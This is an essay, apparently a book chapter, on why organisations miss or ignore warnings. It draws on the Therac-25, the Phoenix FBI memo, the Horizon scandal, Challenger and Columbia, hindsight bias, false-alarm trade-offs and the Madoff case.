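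The instructions also helped people Hager had never met. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, used an older model, the Therac-20, to teach students. Its fuses blew whenever a new class started and then gave no trouble for months. After hearing about the Texas fault, Borger found that beginners' odd ways of correcting their typing set off the same software error. The Therac-20's separate safety circuits had been shutting off the beam, so for years the error was only a nuisance.

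AECL's failures to reproduce the fault had meant very little, since its engineers could have tested the machine for a month at a careful typing speed and found nothing. Hager had also seen two accidents with the same operator and the same error message, an advantage that nobody in Georgia, Ontario or Washington had. He still found only one fault. In January 1987 a different fault gave a second patient at Yakima perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the machine then skipped its check of the turntable. The patient developed a striped burn. The staff recognised it, re-examined the woman from 1985 and concluded that she had received an overdose too.

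It isn't clear whether AECL hid the earlier cases. Leveson and Turner find its answer to Hager odd, since it knew at least about Hamilton and Yakima. But investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that AECL had no system for following up suspected accidents, so the people who answered the hospitals may not have known what their colleagues knew. Either way, telling a hospital that there were no other cases did more harm than saying nothing, because it made a lack of information look like evidence that the machine was safe.

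The users formed their own group in 1986 and complained that AECL told them too little. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. At the group's second meeting, in March 1987, users, regulators and the company went through all six accidents together. A Canadian regulator recalled that they needed only one day to agree on what to do.

### The Phoenix memo and Zacarias Moussaoui

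On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo about an "inordinate number" of people of investigative interest who were studying aviation in Arizona. He suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to the United States so they could later attack civil aviation. Williams asked headquarters to consider contacting aviation schools, seeking authority to check students' visas, and discussing his theory with other intelligence agencies.

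The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) traces what happened to the memo. Williams addressed it to six people at headquarters and two in New York. Before the attacks of 11 September, three of the eight read it, and a fourth, the acting head of the bin Laden unit, heard a short description. The other four never saw it. The FBI's computer system alerted only the employee assigned a memo, and the other addressees had to search for their own names to find it.

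At headquarters the memo went to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, who thought it belonged with the bin Laden unit. An analyst there agreed to take it, and on 7 August the first analyst marked it closed. The second analyst meant to do some research but was busy with more urgent threats, and had not returned to it by 11 September. She sent it to a colleague in a field office, who found it interesting but did not reply. The New York agent who read it thought the links to bin Laden were "tenuous, at best".

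Their doubts were reasonable. Men from the Middle East had long trained at American flight schools, which were cheaper and better than schools elsewhere. Williams himself called the memo a hunch, marked it "routine" and expected an answer to take months. He was thinking mainly of people who might learn where to plant a bomb or how to sabotage an aircraft.

On 16 August, nine days after the analyst closed the memo, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen taking flying lessons who they suspected was planning a hijacking. They wanted a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to search his belongings, which required evidence tying him to a foreign power or terrorist group. Headquarters told them that their evidence, including information from France, did not establish such a tie.

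The head of the Radical Fundamentalist Unit was the obvious person to connect the two cases. His name was first on Williams's memo, and the full report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General shows that his unit handled the request from Minneapolis. But he did not see the memo until after the attacks. The CIA could not easily have made the connection either. Its director heard about Moussaoui in August, in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the FBI had not sent the agency the memo.

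The two reports were nearly independent. Williams drew on several investigations in Arizona, while the Minneapolis case began with a flight school's suspicions about one student. Together they would have justified more urgency, although the memo did not mention Moussaoui and would not have supplied the missing legal link. The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, did not think that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but it thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

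### Horizon

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall it showed. When they phoned about shortfalls they could not explain, many were told that nobody else was having this problem. Over the next sixteen years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

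The sub-postmasters had to find one another. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and others who had thought they were alone came forward. The public inquiry concluded in the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

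### Would anyone have seen the connection at the time?

Connections like these may look obvious only in hindsight, and Barry Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly for that reason. A fairer test is to imagine an ordinary index of reports by product, place, subject and type of harm, and ask what someone would have found by checking a new report against it on the day it arrived.

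| Reports | What they had in common | Would an index have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns at Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima | Same machine, same kind of injury | Yes |
| Horizon shortfalls at different branches | Same software, same complaint | Yes |
| The Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest | Suspected extremists learning about aviation | Yes, if someone searched by subject |
| Blown fuses in Chicago and burns in Texas | The same error in two models' software | No |

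The Therac-25 is the clearest case. If an AECL employee had checked an index of injuries involving that machine when Yakima's letter arrived, they would have found the Hamilton injury without needing a theory about the software. They would also have found the Marietta lawsuit if the company's lawyers had entered it. But an index of every malfunction would have been useless because the machine malfunctioned so often. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days it produced about 40 dose-rate faults alone.

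Horizon is a slightly harder case, because some shortfalls in thousands of branches did come from theft or mistakes. An index of reports would have been enough to stop staff from telling callers that they were the only ones with a problem, but it could not have shown who was innocent.

The FBI already had something like an index. Williams's memo had been in its computer system since 27 July, and employees could search the text. An analyst and an auditor in New York came across it while looking for other things. A search for flight training would probably also have turned up many false leads, and whoever read the results would still have had to decide that the memo mattered.

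The objection is right about the fuses. No sensible index would have grouped a nuisance in a Chicago classroom with a burn in Texas, and Borger made the connection only because someone had already explained the fault. The objection also has some force against the other cases, because inquiries examine systems that failed. Nobody knows how many manufacturers have received three similar complaints that turned out to be unrelated. But AECL could have telephoned three hospitals and compared notes without believing that its machine was burning people.

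Even a good index contains only the incidents people report. In 1986 American law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA, but it did not require hospitals to report them to anyone. A government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

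## Known anomalies that come to be accepted

An organisation can record and track a fault, discuss it for years and still come to regard it as harmless. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known anomaly because nothing bad has yet followed from it. She drew the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She summarises the case in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997).

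People who normalise an anomaly know about it but think they understand it. The engineers responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch and presented it at formal reviews. They were not reckless in the usual sense of seeing a serious danger and going ahead anyway, because they had persuaded themselves that the danger was small. Better reporting can cure ignorance, and the threat of punishment may deter concealment and recklessness, but neither does much about people who sincerely believe they have understood the problem.

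### How damaged seals became an acceptable risk

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters assembled from large steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, about 38 feet around and a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. If hot gas got past both, it could destroy the shuttle. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings at all.

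Some engineers doubted the joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, pressure bent its metal parts away from each other and loosened the rings, the opposite of what Thiokol had predicted. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". He also wrote two protest memos for his branch chief to sign, and the commission found no reply to either.

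Then the rings began to come back damaged.

| Flight | What engineers found | Why they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | They blamed holes in the protective putty |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | They calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed two main rings between segments, and heat had reached a backup ring | Exposure was brief and there was a backup |
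| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | They thought a weak leak test had missed a bad seal |

Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a cycle behind these decisions. The engineers found new damage, formally acknowledged that it might be dangerous, studied it, formally accepted it and let the shuttle fly. The next time they found damage, they compared it with what they had accepted before, rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette".

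A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 29% (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29).

The engineers also had technical reasons to accept the damage. To check that the rings would seal, workers pumped air between them, and from late 1983 they gradually raised the pressure. The higher pressure made the test more reliable but blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88% after a further pressure increase. Vaughan found that insiders had expected the frequent erosion, so they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

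But their confidence depended on the backup ring, and Marshall had officially stopped counting on it in December 1982 after tests showed it might not seal once the joint had started to open. Managers continued to treat it as a backup because they thought it would fail only if the parts fitted unusually badly. The April 1985 flight should also have worried them, because the erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, why this had not made him doubt the same calculation for the joints between segments. He replied that those joints already had the stronger leak test, which would have revealed the bad seal. His explanation of that one failure was plausible, but it left the calculation in use even though the erosion had exceeded its maximum.

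In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know the constraint existed.

### Boisjoly's memo and the night before the launch

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, thought the April damage had changed the situation. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. If it failed, he wrote, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to solve the problem, and Lund announced one in August. By October Boisjoly was complaining that managers were not supporting it, and his colleague Robert Ebeling had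 begun a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told the commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted 26 to 29°F for the next morning's launch. On earlier flights, the rings had never been colder than 53°F. In a teleconference that evening with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, Lund recommended not launching below 53°F. This was Thiokol's only no-launch recommendation in 12 years, according to *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data.

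George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He later acknowledged that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson made their case again, using a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they realised they were not persuading the managers. Boisjoly later testified to the commission that Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation.

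When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked for comments and nobody objected. Vaughan found that people at the other two sites did not know the engineers in Utah were still opposed, while those engineers did not know that others had expected a cancellation. The commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist.

Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation of the launch was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony first. According to the magazine Astronomy, this explanation included the stereotyping of Thiokol's engineers as outsiders. But Hardy was prepared to let Thiokol, an outside company, stop the launch, which suggests that the main problem was not that warnings were discounted because of the status of the people giving them. Thiokol's own managers withdrew the objection.

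### How good the warning was as evidence

Boisjoly was afraid because cold rubber is stiff, so the ring would move into place more slowly and gas might pass it before it sealed. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The flight of January 1985, with rings at 53°F, had left jet-black soot around wide arcs of two joints. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had soot too. Boisjoly replied that the warmer flight had left less soot and that it was not as black. When people asked him to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't.

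The test results conflicted. In one test, machinery pulled metal plates away from a compressed rubber ring to see whether the ring would follow. At 100°F it stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not touched the metal after ten minutes. The backup ring had little chance of sealing after about a third of a second, so the result at 75°F implied trouble even on an ordinary warm day. In two other tests, which did not use a real joint, gas pressure helped push the ring into place and it sealed at 30°F.

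The flight records contained better evidence that nobody presented. According to the commission, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings. There were seven of these, spread between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights go in as well:

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
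| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

(These are the joints between segments. The commission counted 20 warm flights, but the boosters from one of them were lost at sea, so nobody could inspect the rings.)

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been 1 in 253. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights was drawn from the same data. The higher leak-test pressure could also have caused the damage, since all four cold flights came after the pressure was raised. But of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the eleven warm ones did, so pressure alone does not explain the pattern.

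*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from 23 earlier flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. It was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and at least 2% at 60°F. Even at 13%, a manager would have been right to think the shuttle would probably be fine, but waiting for 60°F would have cut the chance of losing seven people by about 11 percentage points in exchange for a delay. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends a curve to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and because the statisticians already knew that temperature had mattered.

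### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Thiokol's engineers had prepared 13 charts, and none of them plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte wrote that with the right graph or table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger" in such cold. He called the gap between the engineers' task and their charts "scandalous".

Boisjoly helped to write a reply. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*, make three objections:

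- The engineers did not know the temperature of every launch, although they had tried to find out.
- They were worried about gas blowing past a ring that had not yet sealed, while Tufte's graph mainly tracked erosion.
- The graph mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, which could be very different. In January 1985 the air was at 64°F while the rings were at 53°F.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but these are serious objections to the graph and to Tufte's charge of incompetence. They are weaker objections to the pattern itself, because the commission's comparison counted blow-by as well as erosion and used estimated joint temperatures. The commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. Both had a year to do so after the cold flight of January 1985. On the evening before the launch,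 the engineers had only a few hours and were faxing charts as they finished them.

Tufte's confidence about the effect of a graph is harder to justify, because someone who trusted the backup ring could have seen the same pattern and expected more damage to the main ring but no disaster.

### When the burden of proof reverses

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the commission that before this launch "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the change until days later. His engineers could not prove that the joint would fail, partly because it was more likely to hold than to fail.

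Suppose one rule allows a launch only if the chance of disaster is below 1%, and another cancels a launch only if the chance is above 50%. If everyone agrees that the evidence puts the chance at 13%, the shuttle stays on the ground under the first rule and flies under the second. The rules conflict for any estimate between 1% and 50%, a range that probably includes most honest warnings about a new danger.

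The participants disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Vaughan's explanation allows that they were sincere. She argues that NASA's engineering culture required rigorous numbers behind every recommendation, and that managers applied this standard to recommendations to stop as well as recommendations to fly. Requiring numbers protects a crew when engineers say a rocket is safe, but it endangers the crew when engineers have good reasons for doubt and no numbers to support them.

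### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew on 1 February 2003. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that a piece of foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and that the shuttle broke apart on its return. The original requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most of the flights that cameras had recorded. NASA had come to treat this mainly as a maintenance problem.

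While Columbia was in orbit, Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. On 21 January he emailed a manager in his engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped a request to the Defense Department. She had looked for someone with a mandatory requirement for the pictures and found nobody, but she had not consulted the team assessing the damage. Rocha then wrote an angry email about the decision and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

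The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had again reversed the burden of proof, by making engineers show that the wing was unsafe before they could have the pictures they needed to find out whether it was. The board also found that rank and hierarchy had kept dissent from reaching senior managers. Rocha had gone through his own department instead of the shuttle programme's chain of command, so managers regarded the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something necessary for the mission.

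Taking pictures would have been a small effort compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew. Managers doubted that anything could be done about serious damage, and if nothing could be done, there was no point in looking for it. The board later judged that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had found the damage early in the flight.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The commission blamed managers more directly than Vaughan does. It found that Thiokol's management changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the commission as arguing that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent "a predictable accident".

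Vaughan thinks the launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules of their workplace. She points out that the engineers who objected that night had for years recommended flying. If managers had believed the launch was unsafe, they could also have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She agrees that schedule pressure mattered, but argues that it affected everyone, including the engineers, who rushed to finish their charts before the ground crew began fuelling.

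Her account explains the years before the launch well, because the reviews show engineers and managers accepting the damage together. It is less convincing about the last night. Managers could have launched in the afternoon instead, which suggests that they did not think they were gambling with lives, but the schedule could still have affected how much proof they demanded. Vaughan also says NASA's managers followed every launch rule, but the commission found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to the next level of management, as NASA required.

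Columbia is some evidence for Vaughan's view. After Challenger, NASA fixed the joint, replaced the managers responsible and tightened its rules, but 17 years later different managers accepted a different anomaly. The board's agreement with her is not independent support, though, because she took part in its investigation.

The normalisation of deviance also does little to explain why Marshall's managers did not tell their superiors about the dispute. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy warned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, by telephone that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he did not mention the O-rings. He told the commission that people at his own level had resolved that issue, and that the launch broke no rule that would have required him to report it.

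## False alarms, and the bias in histories of ignored warnings

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, argued against launching Challenger in the cold, and he is famous because the shuttle broke up. A later estimate put the chance of joint failure at 13%, so the launch was likely to succeed. If it had, few people outside Thiokol would know about his warning. Historians usually find ignored warnings by starting from a disaster and working backwards, so nearly all the warnings they find are correct.

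It is hard to draw a general lesson from histories of ignored warnings because they tend to include only the warnings that proved correct. Suppose organisations ignore 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are correct. Ten disasters follow, and an inquiry into each finds someone who saw it coming. Every ignored warning in the history books was then correct, although 99% of all ignored warnings were wrong. The books would look the same if organisations had ignored 20 warnings or 100,000, as long as the same 10 were correct.

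| | The danger was real | There was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warning ignored | Famous: Opana, the Therac-25, Challenger | Hardly ever recorded |
| Warning acted on | Often forgotten, because nothing happened | Sometimes recorded, if the action was expensive |

Estimating how often ignored warnings are right requires counting the ignored warnings about dangers that did not exist, and hardly anyone counts those. There is also some bias in the other direction, because correct warnings that people heeded in time leave little trace. Despite these biases, a history can explain how a particular warning failed. Leveson and Turner's account of why AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Therac-25 fault would be just as good if every other complaint the company received had been mistaken.

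### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Hindsight distorts how we judge the cases we do hear about. In experiments first published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes for each. One group wasn't told what had happened, while four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the account.

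Students who weren't told the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, telling students that an outcome had happened raised their estimate of its probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts they thought mattered. Students who thought the British had won considered it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while students who thought the Gurkhas had won did not.

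Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. They still rated the outcome they had read about 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of people who had not known the outcome, and those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high for it. An inquiry has much the same task when it tries to reconstruct what an officer like Tyler could have foreseen.

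The size of the hindsight effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. In Fischhoff's own data, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Doubling the odds of a danger that looked 3.9% likely raises its probability only to about 7.5%, so an effect of that size could not make a weak warning look conclusive. But the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely, and most disasters had seemed very unlikely.

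### Why fewer misses usually mean more false alarms

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have preconceptions and little time, and reforms wear off once the shock that prompted them has passed. He thought the people who receive intelligence make more of the crucial mistakes than those who collect or analyse it.

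Betts also thought that most remedies create new problems. For example, officials often resolve to assume the worst after a surprise. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) summarizes his argument that officials who treat every threat as serious become less sensitive to the real ones. A devil's advocate has a similar weakness, because colleagues can dismiss an objection that somebody was required to make.

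The trade-off between missing real warnings and passing false ones can be severe. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 5 are real. Its normal screen catches 90% of the real reports and rejects 95% of the false ones, so it passes an average of 4.5 real reports and about 500 false ones a month. The office could make the screen more lenient, so that it catches 99% of the real reports but rejects only 80% of the false ones, or stricter, so that it catches 60% and rejects 99.5%.

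| Screen | Real reports passed each month | False reports passed each month | Share of passed reports that are real | Real reports missed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.95 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| Normal | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% | 6 |
| Strict | 3 | 50 | 6% | 24 |

If each report that passes takes an hour to examine, the normal screen keeps about three people busy full time, and the lenient one about twelve. A reviewer who examines 100 reports that passed the normal screen has about a 41% chance of finding nothing real, and may well conclude that the work is pointless. That chance is higher with the lenient screen, though it will seem the obvious choice after a disaster.

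Rejecting everything would make the office right 99.95% of the time. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues brought him predictions of war, and he denied every one. He reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." He missed both world wars, but if he heard one such prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time.

Better evidence eases the trade-off. A screen that still caught 90% of real reports but rejected 99% of false ones would pass 100 false reports instead of 500. A second check on the reports that pass can have a similar effect. Betts accepted that modest reforms could reduce the number of failures.

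The claim that some failures are inevitable does not excuse any particular one. *Bringing Politics Back In* quotes an intelligence expert who points out that a Hamas attack was exactly the sort of worst case Israeli officials were supposed to worry about.

### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

False alarms do further harm if they make people ignore the next warning. The evidence from tornadoes is mixed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes research which found that a higher rate of false alarms significantly increased deaths and injuries. In 2011 nearly 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and James Spann, a meteorologist there, has no doubt that the false alarms killed people. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, the same year, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens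 had made many residents complacent.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto, however, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Most respondents overestimated how accurate the warnings were. The two findings could both be true, since one concerns deaths and the other concerns survey answers. Residents may also respond more to the sirens they hear every week than to a false alarm rate they never see. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends telling the public how uncertain a warning is and, if it proves false, explaining why.

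Officials who hear repeated warnings keep count of them and remember who gave them. In May 1973 David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, thought war was more likely than military intelligence did, and he was wrong. According to a personal communication that Betts cites, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and so he failed to sway his colleagues in October. Davis (2003), a CIA scholar, lists the memory of earlier false warnings among the reasons that officials reject or delay action on new ones. Some of those earlier warnings may not have been false. If an enemy calls off an attack because the defenders have mobilised, the people who predicted the attack seem to have been wrong.

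A false warning that governments believe can also waste money and military forces and damage a country's credibility abroad (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Telling leaders that "Today is not the day" was one of the most important jobs of American intelligence during the Cold War.

Officials also need to guard against believing too readily. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or accepting things that were not true. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Stories of ignored warnings suggest that officials would more often reject things that were true, but judging a written question differs from deciding whether to act on a colleague's alarm.

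### Looking for the false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count false alarms in environmental and health regulation. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions:

- Regulators suspected a risk and took mandatory action against it, such as a ban or a compulsory label. A decision to study the risk further did not count.
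- Later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. About a third involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in about another third the evidence was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or the difficulty was that removing one danger would create another.

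The most expensive of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and several theories of the time implied that a major epidemic was due. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The programme stopped in December after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal.

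The decision may still have been reasonable. According to Dujmovic (2007), Betts says in a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, that it is possible to be wrong for the right reasons. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only the financial loss, and assuming the vaccine would have prevented all of it, the programme was worth its original budget if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 3.5%. If the vaccine would have prevented only half the loss, the threshold was 7%.

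The planners did neglect a less drastic option. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes show no real discussion of this, although some experts say that the director of the Center for Disease Control rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. He had some grounds, since the 1957 pandemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone. But an open discussion would have treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as separate decisions.

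Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support their broad conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. The 88 cases came from critics' lists, not a sample of all warnings, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The report series they wrote for had also collected misses on purpose, so its long list of them is a poor basis for comparison.

Their second condition is also hard to meet, because proving that something is harmless can take decades. They report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The study still damages the critics' case, because the critics chose these examples of needless regulation themselves, and about a third of the dangers were real.

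### The MMR vaccine

The first condition leaves out one of the most harmful false alarms of recent decades. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British gut specialist, and his colleagues published a study of twelve children that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of the injection. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classify the episode as an "unregulated alarm".

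Many parents acted on the warning even though regulators did not. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, and measles came back. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 led to more than 1,000 reported cases, many in children who had missed the vaccine during the scare. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the findings in 2004, and The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010.

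The parents could have been sincere. Children have the injection around the age when autism often becomes noticeable. Suppose 600,000 children a year have it, 1% of them are autistic, and the first signs appear at a random time in the following year. Then about 230 families a year would see signs within two weeks by chance alone. Each would have a vivid story and no way of knowing about the other 5,770 or so families whose children's signs appeared later.

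The episode has much in common with the histories of warnings that were right. Parents noticed something, a doctor from another specialty took them seriously, and the authorities had a policy to defend. Anyone who had learned from those histories to trust the outsider would have been badly misled.

### The Cassandra coefficient

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy use the name "Cassandras" for experts whose correct predictions are ignored, after the Trojan princess whose prophecies nobody believed. They examine cases such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and derive from them a "Cassandra coefficient" meant to identify warnings worth heeding.

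The coefficient has 24 factors in four groups: the warning, the decision makers, the predictor and the critics. One is whether the predicted event has never happened before, which makes people reluctant to believe in it. Others are whether responsibility is spread among many people, whether the decision makers lack the expertise to understand the data, and whether the predictor has an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy meant the factors to guide an analyst's judgement, not to serve as a formula (Garber, 2017, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*).

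Many of these factors explain why people ignore a warning, which is a separate question from whether the warning is true. An off-putting personality may well be common among ignored experts who were right. But if it is equally common among those who were wrong, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence for or against a warning. To find out, Clarke and Eddy would have needed a comparable set of people whose predictions failed, and the book gives such people little space.

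In a comment below Clarke's article *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette, a reader makes the same point. Someone could start a blog for each major city predicting its economic collapse, and would be right about a few cities without deserving any credit.

Clarke requires a Cassandra to be a recognised expert who works from data, and thinks a genuine one will invite other experts to prove the data wrong. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* quotes him as saying, "It just can't be any old person off the street". These requirements would remove a great many false alarms, but they would also exclude the tenants of Grenfell Tower, the sub-postmasters and the undertaker who noticed Harold Shipman's dead patients.

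### Testing the coefficient on Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a financier, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, first wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about him in 2000. In 2005 Markopolos sent a longer paper listing about 30 red flags, including that Madoff's stated strategy would have needed more stock options than existed. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

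In 2009 the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported that detailed complaints had given the agency "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Inspector General Report*, 2009). He counted six substantive complaints over sixteen years (The Rational Walk, *SEC Madoff Failures*, 2009). He also found that some staff had discounted Markopolos because he was neither an investor nor an insider and seemed to want a reward. His possible financial motive was a fair reason for caution but had no bearing on how many options existed.

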